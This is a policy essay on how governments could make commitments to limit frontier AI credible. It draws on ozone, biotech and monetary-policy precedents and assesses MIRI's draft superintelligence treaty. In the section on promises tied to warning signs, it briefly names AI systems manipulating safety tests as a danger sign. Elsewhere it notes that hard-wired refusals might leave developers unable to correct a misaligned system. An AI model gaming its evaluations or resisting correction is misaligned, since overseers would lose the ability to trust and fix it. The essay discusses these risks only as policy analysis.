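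Two monitoring networks, with 13 remote stations between them, could show that someone was releasing CFC-11 but not exactly where. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used wind records to trace plumes of polluted air measured at stations in South Korea and Japan. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, they attributed at least 40–60% of the global increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found widespread illegal use by foam makers there, according to its *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*.

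China inspected factories in late 2018 and 2019 and announced tougher enforcement. Global CFC-11 emissions had risen from about 56,000 tonnes a year before the breach to about 69,000 in 2014–2018. They fell to 52,000 in 2019, according to Montzka, Dutton and colleagues' *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (2021). Emissions from eastern China fell by about two-thirds from their 2014–2017 average. CIRES's *Emissions of a banned ozone-depleting gas are back on the decline* (2021) called the discovery the treaty's first real test.

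The treaty passed, but it is less clear how much the exposure achieved. Park, Western and colleagues (2021) found in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* that emissions of two chemicals linked to making CFC-11 began to fall one or two years before CFC-11 emissions did. Production therefore probably declined during 2017 and 2018, and may have started to decline before the first study appeared in May 2018. Park and colleagues say only that reporting and enforcement "perhaps" prevented a long delay in the ozone layer's recovery. Chinese inspectors found far less illegal production than the measurements implied, and NOAA (2021), the American agency that runs one of the networks, said nobody had identified the source of the remaining emissions.

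The breach took about five years to detect. In the game where two states each choose to race or restrain, a state would forgo a breach that stays hidden that long only if its discount factor were at least 0.95. But the culprits were apparently companies saving money on foam, and China's government gained no lead over anyone by protecting them, so it could enforce the ban without giving up anything important.

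*CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* reports continuing emissions of carbon tetrachloride, another ozone-destroying chemical, more than a decade after countries phased out most uses. Reported and measured emissions of one HFC also differ. Scientists can find such discrepancies without anyone's permission because gases cross borders. A training run, by contrast, releases nothing that a foreign station can sample. Analysts can use satellite images to spot a large data centre and estimate its power use, but not to tell whether it is training a forbidden model.

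### Whether the treaty was easy because it was cheap

Sceptics reply that governments kept the Montreal Protocol because it required so little of them. Sunstein (2011), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the United States accepted this treaty and rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change because of the costs and benefits it expected from each. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 1988) estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion up to 2075 and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided deaths from skin cancer. It estimated that the benefits would still be about $1.4 trillion if no other country acted.

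On those numbers, the United States was better off cutting CFCs whatever other countries did, so it had no incentive to cheat, unlike the states in the repeated game.

The benefits depended partly on a moral choice about how much weight to give future generations. According to DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, officials gave them the same weight as the present generation, which settled the comparison in favour of protecting the ozone layer. Daniel Magraw, in a comment on Sunstein's article, doubts that cost-benefit analysis is reliable enough to explain such decisions and thinks governments may act for other reasons. Still, a government that expected benefits more than a hundred times the costs had enough reason to act on those grounds alone.

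The sceptics are therefore mostly right about why the United States joined. They are less convincing about why the treaty grew stricter, because the cost of a ban was not fixed in advance. DuPont had stopped work on substitutes when it expected no regulation and resumed when it expected some, so the prospect of a ban helped to lower its cost. The trade rules and the fund also brought in countries for which the balance of costs and benefits was much less favourable.

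AI companies could respond to a cap in a similar way, by getting more use out of permitted models or developing systems that are easier to control. Many customers would accept these substitutes, but a government seeking a military lead over its rival, or an investor who has paid for the most capable model in the world, would not. Trade limits would also be harder to apply to AI than to a short list of chemicals. The economist Barrett warns that trade restrictions strong enough to enforce a climate treaty may lack credibility and legitimacy. Restrictions on AI may have the same problem, because AI, like greenhouse gas emissions, is becoming part of how companies make almost everything.

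### The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists learned in the early 1970s to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and inserting DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer. The request had no legal force, but no one is known to have defied it.

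The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 around 140 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its risk. They recommended using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, and sealed facilities for the more dangerous experiments. A few experiments stayed off limits. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this advice into rules for the researchers it funded.

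The NIH relaxed its rules substantially from 1979 onwards, as experiments suggested that the dangers were smaller than scientists had feared. Conditional limits are supposed to change with the evidence. But commercial interest was also growing. The NIH rules did not bind privately funded companies, and Congress considered more than a dozen bills to extend the rules to them but passed none.

Restraint was easy during the pause, since everyone waited together and nobody yet had a product to sell. It became harder once teams were competing. In 1977 scientists in San Francisco who were racing to copy the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and started again with approved material. AI laboratories are already competing, so they are more like the insulin teams than like Berg's colleagues in 1974.

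### Pauses on making viruses more dangerous

Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new abilities. In the controversial ones, researchers make viruses deadlier or more contagious to learn how they might evolve. In 2011 two teams revealed that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to a 60-day pause, which they extended to a year.

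The US government imposed a longer pause in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals through the air, and asked researchers already funded for such work to stop voluntarily. The pause initially halted 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted ten. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government began reviewing such projects individually before funding them.

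That pause lasted just over three years and bound only people who wanted federal money. It seriously set back a few laboratories, which lost time and staff, but the country as a whole lost very little. Foreign and privately funded scientists could carry on, so the pause reduced the danger only to the extent that American grants had been funding the risky work.

President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025 went further. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended such funding in the United States until the White House wrote a new policy. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal research money for up to five years. In the following months the NIH asked its grant holders to identify affected work and told researchers on dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis, to suspend it. The new policy was due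 within 120 days, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without one, so the suspension continued and researchers still did not know exactly which work it covered.

The order also called for stricter screening of synthetic DNA, which companies make from a digital sequence and ship to customers. Berman (2026), in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, treats the order as an example of a government using research funding to make customers buy only from companies that screen for dangerous sequences. Much of the industry already screens voluntarily, but companies outside the industry association don't have to. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology easily ordered gene fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Berman notes that many governments fear mandatory screening would put their companies at a disadvantage, and suggests that large economies could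 require screening by any company that wants to sell there. This would apply the ozone treaty's trade rule to biology.

### The understanding against editing babies' genes

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, so any resulting child can pass the change to later generations. At a summit in Washington in December 2015, scientists from several countries, including China, declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until doing so was safe and had broad public support. The declaration was not binding, but many countries had their own laws. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited this, a few with exceptions, and that none explicitly allowed it.

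In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Scientists in China and abroad condemned him, and his university dismissed him. Chinese guidelines had prohibited the procedure since 2003 but attached no clear criminal penalty, so a court in Shenzhen convicted him of practising medicine illegally. In December 2019 it sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, or about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. China then made implanting edited embryos a specific crime punishable by up to seven years in prison.

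Several foreign scientists knew of or suspected He's experiment, but nobody stopped it in time. The understanding nevertheless survived. No other scientist has publicly reported such a birth, and a Russian biologist who announced similar plans in 2019 did not carry them out. Other scientists lost nothing by holding back after He's breach, because he had gained neither a useful treatment nor a lead. A company that broke an AI cap might gain a useful product and a lead, and its competitors would then have a reason to follow.

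Couples can also usually avoid passing on a serious genetic disease by testing embryos and choosing an unaffected one, so restraint on editing embryos denies a treatment to very few people. That restraint may become harder to maintain as investors fund the research. In 2025 Preventive, an American company, announced about $30 million for research on editing embryos.

### Features of lasting restraint

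The ozone treaty had nearly all the features in the table below, while the limits on biology had fewer. People tend to cite these cases because restraint worked in them, so the table can't show how often restraint with the same features fails. The last two rows probably matter most for AI, since the other features mainly help governments enforce a limit they already want to keep.

| Feature | Where it helped | Does frontier AI have it? |
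|---|---|---|
| Few organisations can do the restricted thing | CFC makers; the first recombinant DNA laboratories | Yes for now, but cheaper training and copied models are eroding it |
| An acceptable substitute | New refrigerants; weakened bacteria; embryo testing | Partly: existing models suit most users, but not governments or companies seeking a lead |
| Those who stay out or cheat lose something valuable | Ozone trade bans; research grants; He's career and freedom | Partly: the United States restricts chip exports, but not to enforce a shared limit |
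| Payment for those who bear the cost | The ozone fund | No |
| Limits can change without a new treaty | Ozone schedules; NIH rules on DNA | Only within countries and the EU; no international cap exists |
| Outsiders can detect a breach without permission | CFC-11 in the air | Partly: large data centres are visible, but not what they compute |
| Broad agreement on the danger | Ozone after 1985; edited babies | No: experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is |
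| Holding back costs participants little | The American ozone decision; the seven-month DNA pause | No: companies and investors could lose enormous sums |
| Breaking the limit alone brings no lasting advantage | CFC-11; He's experiment | Probably not: a lead could bring profit and military power |

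## Making a commitment harder to break

Restraint lasted in ozone and biology in large part because of conditions inherent to those fields, such as cheap substitutes and little reward for cheating, which governments cannot easily reproduce for AI. But governments can choose how to design a commitment and what they would lose by breaking it.

### Paying to be believed

A rival has little reason to believe a promise that any government could make without giving something up. Political scientists therefore study costly signals, which are actions burdensome enough that an insincere government might not take them. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) sorts these signals by when the government bears the burden and whether the burden depends on what it does later.

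| Signal | When the government pays | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | Announcing a training cap publicly, so that voters and allies can punish a retreat |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Building laboratories to test AI models |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Paying every year to account for the chips in data centres |
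| Reducible costs | Now, but keeping the promise recovers some of the cost | Placing chips with another country, which may seize them after a breach |

The examples of testing laboratories and chip accounting come from a brief by CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University. In Quek's experiments, all four signals made a government more believable at high cost, but only reducible costs did so at low cost. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon surveyed members of Israel's parliament for *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* and found that tying hands and sinking costs both affected how resolved the members thought a leader was. However, a government's willingness to fight does not show that it is also willing to hold back.

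Patell and Guest apply the four signals to an American promise not to threaten rivals' survival, rather than to a promise to slow AI development. They conclude that sunk costs would not reassure anyone, because an aggressive government gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack while it builds its AI, and so would be just as willing to bear them. Instalment costs have the same weakness. Tying hands and reducible costs are more promising because they change what the government will want to do later, though the power-shift problem could still make the penalty too small to matter.

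Sunk costs could work better for a promise to slow AI development, because some of them also make the promise harder to break. A government that scraps a half-built data centre loses money and would also need longer to train a forbidden model. A new testing laboratory may cost as much, but the government could still train that model just as quickly. A rival should therefore judge a sunk cost more by what it prevents than by its size.

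Patell and Guest's main example of a reducible cost is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the government keeps its word. If the third party returned the deposit on a fixed date, the government could wait for that date and then break the promise. To avoid this, they suggest housing American AI chips abroad. American companies could use the chips remotely while the promise held, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. The host would have to be willing to act against the chips and able to resist pressure not to. American companies are already building large data centres in the United Arab Emirates, but the UAE relies on American protection and would probably not seize them on China's behalf. Forethought, a research group, mentions the cruder idea of putting American data centres where other countries could easily attack them, for example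 in space.

### Making a breach impossible or automatic

Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that would make breaking the promise extremely difficult or impossible. For example, the United States could build only AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities, or that refuse to use them against other countries even when an operator asks.

Nobody can yet make an AI system refuse reliably, and rivals would also need proof that no secret system existed. A system built for ordinary science might still invent a weapon or help build a successor with no guarantee of refusal. Developers could try to make each system refuse to help build such a successor, but Patell and Guest warn that this could leave developers unable to correct a system whose goals turn out to be wrong.

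A guarantee for a training cap would more likely be built into the chips. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) mentions proposals in which each country holds keys to the others' AI infrastructure and can stop development there by withholding them. Finke assumes no such system will be available, and Patell and Guest cite an estimate that chips with suitable built-in controls could take several years to develop.

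An automatic penalty is less drastic. Patell and Guest imagine a switch that would cut power to important American military data centres if the United States struck first. A rival could try to trigger it with forged evidence, and a false alarm could be disastrous.

The Iran nuclear deal had a partly automatic penalty called snapback. If a party to the deal formally complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia or China could normally veto new sanctions, but under this rule a veto could only block the vote to keep the old ones lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the UN restored the sanctions the next month. Russia and China refused to recognise them, so the procedure got around the veto but could not make every country enforce the sanctions. It also did not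 prevent the United States from leaving the deal in 2018.

Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept escrow or automatic penalties today, and they doubt that it should. They are more hopeful about combining weaker measures, such as regular diplomacy and more power for Congress over the use of force. Congress would have to draft such laws carefully. A 2014 bill on war powers covered only combat operations that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week, and an attack using advanced AI could be over sooner.

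### Giving the decision to an independent body

Governments have much more experience handing decisions to officials whom politicians cannot easily dismiss. They did this with interest rates to deal with the problem of time inconsistency. A government that promises low inflation may later want to stimulate the economy before an election, and people who expect this will raise prices and wages in advance.

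Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries in 1993 and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no loss of growth or jobs. Adam Posen attributed this to another selection effect. He argued that countries with a powerful financial industry tend to have both low inflation and independent central banks, because that industry dislikes inflation. But when Britain's new government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in May 1997, investors' expectations of long-term inflation, judging by bond prices, soon fell by roughly half a percentage point. Britain's financial industry had not changed, so the transfer of power itself probably made low inflation more believable.

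Legal independence alone is not enough to secure a commitment. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found in 1992 that central banks' legal independence was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones, where how often the bank's head changed mattered more. Turkey's president dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021, and inflation passed 80% in 2022.

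An AI agency with the power to refuse licences could similarly protect a cap from a minister who wanted to approve a popular product. It would have a harder job than a central bank, because inflation is a published number and there is no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI system is. It would also depend on the companies for information and experienced staff. In the United States, its members might not have secure jobs, because President Trump has removed members of several commissions that Congress designed to be independent.

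Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 gives an independent body less power. It sets a legal target for 2050 and requires the government to set five-year limits on emissions about 12 years in advance. A committee of experts advises on the limits and reports to Parliament every year, but ministers and Parliament make the decisions. Britain met the first three limits, helped by the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. Courts ruled in 2022 and 2024 that the government's plans for meeting later ones were unlawful. The Act has made governments explain their decisions and has outlasted several of them. It passed with almost unanimous support, but in October 2025 the Conservative leader Kemi Badenoch promised to repeal it, which would take only an ordinary majority in Parliament.

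Bodies that represent future generations have been more fragile. Israel's parliament created a commissioner in 2001 who could demand information and delay bills to prepare an opinion on them. Parliament never appointed another after the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, and it abolished the post in 2010. Hungary elected an ombudsman for future generations in 2008 with strong powers to intervene in environmental cases. The constitution that took effect in 2012 reduced the post to a deputy position with weaker powers in a general ombudsman's office. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016 who mainly makes recommendations. Three cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that politicians are quicker to remove or weaken a body that can obstruct them. Central banks can also obstruct politicians, but investors punish a government that attacks one, whereas investors in AI companies might welcome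 an attack on an AI regulator.

### Promising something narrower

A government can also make a promise more reliable by promising less. Chiba and colleagues examined how states wrote their alliances between 1815 and 2003. Of the alliances that required members to coordinate against an enemy, 32% obliged them only to consult each other in a crisis. Of the pacts that promised military defence, 45% applied only in specified circumstances. Alliances among democracies were more likely to have each kind of limit. Chiba and colleagues argue that democratic leaders expect voters to punish a broken promise, so they avoid promises they may not want to keep.

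Governments sometimes choose a strong promise because they don't trust their successors. *Democratic Reliability, Precommitment of Successor Governments, and the Choice of Alliance Commitment* (Mattes, 2012) studied alliances from 1945 to 2003. It found that governments were more likely to choose a defence pact over a consultation pact when their likely successors disagreed with them about the alliance and when they expected to lose power soon, provided that the drawbacks of binding themselves were not too great. A strong AI treaty may likewise come from a government that expects its opponents to want to leave, so a rival should not assume that the treaty reflects broad agreement at home.

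A narrow AI commitment might bar companies from letting AI systems design their successors without human approval, or require governments to announce very large training runs. Such rules are easier to define and keep than a promise of "safe" AI, and a breach is easier to recognise. But they leave most of the competition to build more powerful AI unrestricted, so they are useful mainly if the danger comes from a few identifiable practices, or if they build the contacts and inspection methods that a broader limit would need.

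### Promises that depend on a warning sign or on others

A government that will not slow AI development today may agree to slow it if a specified danger appears. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two countries agree in advance on early warning signs and on which kinds of AI development they would slow or stop in response. The signs could include AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, or becoming better at manipulating safety tests. Wagman thinks the two governments could agree without sharing broader values, because neither benefits from losing control of an AI system.

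A conditional promise to slow down requires little of a government until the specified sign appears, so it is easier to obtain than an immediate cap. For the same reason, signing it is weak evidence of what the government will do when the sign appears. By then its companies may be close to a valuable product, as in the flood-plain problem. Most of Wagman's signs are also visible mainly inside the company, so the developer would often see them first and could delay reporting them. The promise would be more credible if outside evaluators could declare the condition met and their declaration triggered the slowdown without a new political decision.

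Governments can also write a promise so that it takes effect only when rivals join, as they did with the Montreal Protocol, but the condition has to be precise. The European Union promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 20% by 2020, and by 30% if other developed countries made "comparable" efforts. It never adopted the 30% target. An AI law could instead specify which countries must have a matching cap in force and who decides whether they do.

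Negotiators also have to decide when a limit should end. Finke looked at arms and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, and found that none specified when its goal would be achieved and the treaty would end. If an AI treaty included a test for ending its limits, companies would press to pass it whether or not their systems were safe. Finke recommends a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. Governments could sign before the hardest scientific questions were settled, but they would not yet know those conditions.

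Finke would also let a country leave in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. The period is based on the fastest construction of a large data centre so far, and is meant to let members respond before an outsider can overtake them. Most of the arms treaties discussed earlier require six months or a year, so four months would also give members less time to respond to a partner that left.

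### Benefits a cheater would lose

An agreement is easier to keep if it also brings benefits that a cheater would lose, as with trade and the fund under the Montreal Protocol. Suppose that in the game of two states that can restrain or race, the deal also gives each state a benefit worth b a year, which it loses from the year after a breach. Restraint can then hold when

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P+b).

With the original payoffs (T = 20, R = 6, P = 2), a state with δ = 0.7 breaks the deal if b is 0 but keeps it if b is at least 2. If a year's lead is worth 100 instead of 20, b must be about 36, which is six times what restraint is worth each year. Access to chips, shared medical research or lower tariffs could therefore persuade a state to keep a deal when the gain from breaking it is ordinary, but probably not when the state hopes for a decisive lead.

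The other members also have to be willing to withdraw the benefit. Cutting off a large trading partner hurts their own companies, and each may leave the job to the others. A penalty that several countries have to approve after a breach is less believable than one that applies unless they vote to stop it.

### Small steps in turn

The cuts to short-range nuclear weapons at the end of the Cold War are a good precedent for Schelling's suggestion of dividing a large exchange into small ones. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of these weapons from overseas bases and ships, and he asked Moscow to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Thousands of weapons left service without a treaty or inspectors. The two leaders could move quickly partly because the Soviet Union was collapsing and both worried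 about who would control its weapons. American officials later complained that Russia had not finished its share of the cuts.

Steps that are hard to reverse work best. A destroyed warhead is difficult to replace, so a state that cheats late cannot quickly take back its earlier concessions. A country that lowers its training cap in five stages but keeps all its data centres can undo every stage at once. Scrapping chips or limiting new purchases would be better steps, although the last step in the series would still be risky because a state that cheated then would have no later concession to lose.

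An AI pause could also weaken over time as countries add chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop advancing their AI but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. At first, a country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. After two years of the pause, it would need less than six. In Gan's example, cooperation works only while the leader has at least 6.9 months to respond, and from month 19 it has less than that.

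Halving the price of monitoring keeps cooperation possible until about month 32, while doubling it makes cooperation impossible from the start. At the original price, verified safety research by both sides extends the limit to about month 25. These dates depend on assumed payoffs, so they are illustrations, not forecasts. But the mechanism is plausible, and it is a reason to limit the stock of chips as well as training.

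### Voluntary pledges with penalties

Strict rules for everyone may not be the best way to make developers careful. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares such rules with voluntary pledges in an evolutionary game theory model, where players copy strategies that do well. Pairs of developers race for a large prize. Safe development costs more. Unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast in the main example, but it may cause a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains.

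In this model, taking risks gives the best overall result when the chance of disaster is below about 33%. Above about 78%, developers choose safety without any rules. In between, they cut corners even though both would do better if both were careful. Punishing all unsafe development helps in this middle range, but in the low range it can also suppress risk-taking that is beneficial in the model. A regulator would have to know the true risk to avoid this.

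Han and colleagues then let each pair of developers pledge to act safely, with a penalty that slowed down anyone who broke the pledge. Only developers who had pledged could be punished, so when the risk was low, most took risks without pledging. When the risk was moderate, developers who pledged and punished cheats did well, and others copied them. The pledges worked whether the other developer or an outside institution imposed the penalty, but cheating could persist if the punishment was weak or harmed the punisher too much.

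The model's assumptions suit ordinary product safety better than a danger to everyone. In the model, a disaster harms only the player who took the risk, and players can see unsafe conduct as the race proceeds. If one company's mistake could kill people who never joined the race, a 30% risk would be unacceptable, and a pledge that the company could refuse to sign would not protect them. The model therefore supports attaching penalties to promises such as the 2024 Seoul pledges, but it does not support relying on companies to volunteer as a way to prevent a catastrophe.

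### Coalitions of middle powers

Other countries could try to make commitments by the United States and China, the two leaders in AI, harder to break. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched a joint appeal, published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its 22 signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and the European Commission, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The appeal calls for mandatory safety tests and for UN members to explore an institution that could bring governments together when AI crosses certain levels of ability. It does not specify those levels and is not binding. It also does not directly propose a slowdown, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*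 noted.

The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) noted that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had nevertheless promised to lead work towards a global agreement. Britain and Norway issued their own statement in November. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* commits them only "to explore" cooperation in areas such as computing, defence and safety testing.

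One country acting alone has little influence. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes a policy adviser who told a meeting in Ottawa that if Canada's prime minister called for a pause, "nothing would happen". A large group could do more by controlling access to its markets. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) describes a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan and the EU's members to admit only AI systems that have passed safety tests and independent audits. A company might accept the tests to keep those customers, but it could still train a more dangerous model and use it privately or sell it to its own government.

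Some of these countries also control supplies that AI companies need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan and South Korea dominate production of those chips and their memory. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which has drafted a treaty to halt superintelligence, argues that a coalition controlling chips, factories and cloud computing could enforce a halt even if some countries did not join. Enforcing it would be much harder without the United States, because ASML's machines contain American parts and most of these countries rely on American protection.

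Middle powers also disagree about what they want. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* urges them to pool money and develop their own frontier AI, since the United States and China have about 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity. The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) warns that smaller countries are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. A country that depends on American AI to defend its networks would struggle to block American companies for long. At present the coalition could most usefully supply trusted inspectors, hold assets in escrow or judge whether a warning sign had appeared, provided that Washington and Beijing both wanted a deal.

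### Matching devices to failures

| What goes wrong | What could help | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell what the promise requires | A narrow obligation | It may miss the main danger |
| A new government drops the promise | An independent agency; assets in escrow | Legislatures can abolish agencies; custodians may not act |
| Companies press for relief | An independent agency; benefits tied to compliance | The agency may come to depend on the companies |
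| A government will not accept limits yet | An agreed warning sign | It may ignore the sign when it comes |
| Restraining alone looks foolish | Entry into force when rivals join; small matching steps | Some rivals may never join |
| The limit becomes outdated | Experts who can revise it; limits on chip stocks | They may loosen it under pressure |
| Other countries hesitate to punish a breach | Penalties that take effect unless governments stop them | False alarms; uneven enforcement |
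| An outsider catches up | A coalition that controls chips and markets | The outsider may make its own chips |

None of these devices solves the problem of a secret project that could give its owner a decisive lead. A project that stays hidden triggers no penalties, and if it succeeds, there may be no one left who is strong enough to impose them. A more elaborate promise would not help, though better verification can reduce the danger.

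Regulators, laws and treaties also give little protection when almost everyone in a country changes their mind, as happened in the countries that left the mine ban. Voters and parties who agree that a limit has become dangerous can dismiss the regulator, repeal the law and withdraw from the treaty. Only physical steps, such as scrapping chips, would slow them down.

Design also cannot make a government willing to be bound in the first place. The devices that would most reassure a rival, such as chips under foreign control, require a government to give up the most power in advance. A government that expects to win the AI race has the least reason to accept these devices, even though its promise needs them most.

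## A worked assessment of a draft treaty to halt superintelligence

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, published the full text of a draft treaty to halt its development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains 15 articles and explains the reasons for each. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. No government has proposed either text, and Scher and colleagues call their own numbers guesses, but their draft is specific enough to assess with every check.

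### What the draft requires

The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join. Each party would promise not to build or deploy superintelligence and to stop anyone on its territory from doing so. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell before training whether a model will have that ability, so the draft limits computing operations and AI chips instead.

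| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| New training run above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
| Permitted training above 10²² operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and it may use only listed methods |
| Training below 10²² operations | Unrestricted |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 advanced chips | Only in declared, monitored facilities |
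| Running existing models | Permitted |

The upper limit is a hundredth of the reporting threshold in Biden's order. A technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

The chip rule covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and move it to a declared facility. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members.

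Better training methods could make these limits ineffective, so the draft also restricts research on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, training spread across many sites, and the design of better AI chips. Nobody could fund, publish or teach research that the technical body classed as prohibited.

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. Inspectors would monitor declared facilities continuously, interview researchers and visit suspicious sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year in each country. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Members could also use sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes against a project that broke the rules, even in a country that had never joined.

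The agreement would have no end date. A party could leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

### Putting the draft through the checks

The promise is unusually precise about training. The treaty presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to prove intent. The research ban is much vaguer. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a study of how inspectors could check compliance with the ban, leaves open which research the ban should cover.

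Past agreements offer only moderate encouragement. Developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit by mid-2025, so the draft would be a deep cut in Downs and colleagues' sense. Supporters of a halt often cite arms treaties. Hunt, for example, notes in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that 98% of countries have ratified the chemical weapons ban. Scher uses such precedents more cautiously in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, arguing that governments know how to regulate dangerous things, but not that regulating AI would be easy.

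Either government could leave lawfully with little difficulty. Even if the Senate approved the agreement as a treaty, an American president could probably give notice of withdrawal alone. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify or end important treaties, but it follows the Communist Party leadership and would be unlikely to delay an exit the leadership wanted. The draft has no article on ratification or entry into force, so negotiators would still have to settle when each country became bound.

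Congress would have to pass laws whatever form the agreement took, because the draft requires penalties for prohibited research. Scher and colleagues suggest that the government could take chips under its power to acquire private property for public purposes, with compensation. A ban on publishing research would probably face a free-speech challenge. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the government may suppress nuclear secrets that private citizens work out on their own, because the government dropped a 1979 case against a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb. If the laws survived in court, they could stay in force even if the United States withdrew from the agreement.

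A new government that doubted the danger could also weaken the agreement without leaving it, by blocking inspections, the budget or tighter limits. The head of the technical body could tighten a limit in an emergency, but after 30 days either country could let the change lapse. Scher and colleagues value the consensus rule because it makes the limits hard to relax. But a fixed limit becomes less effective over time. At the rate they cite, the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If the research ban failed completely, in about four years a training run of 10²⁴ operations would match one that takes 10²⁶ today.

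The costs at home would be heavy and immediate. AI companies would probably lose much of their market value, and chip designers could not develop faster AI chips. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 researchers at the leading AI companies, many of whom would need other work. As a precedent, they cite a centre set up in 1994 to employ former Soviet nuclear scientists on peaceful research. Unlike the ozone treaty, the draft contains no fund for companies or countries that lose income.

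Inspectors would probably detect a large breach but could miss a small one. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find a site with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. At the speed they assume, 1,000 hidden chips could complete a prohibited run of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, although one of 10²⁶ would take more than three years. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) call the computing threshold at which a policy stops being effective the "enforcement breaking point". Better training methods would lower the dangerous level of computing towards that point.

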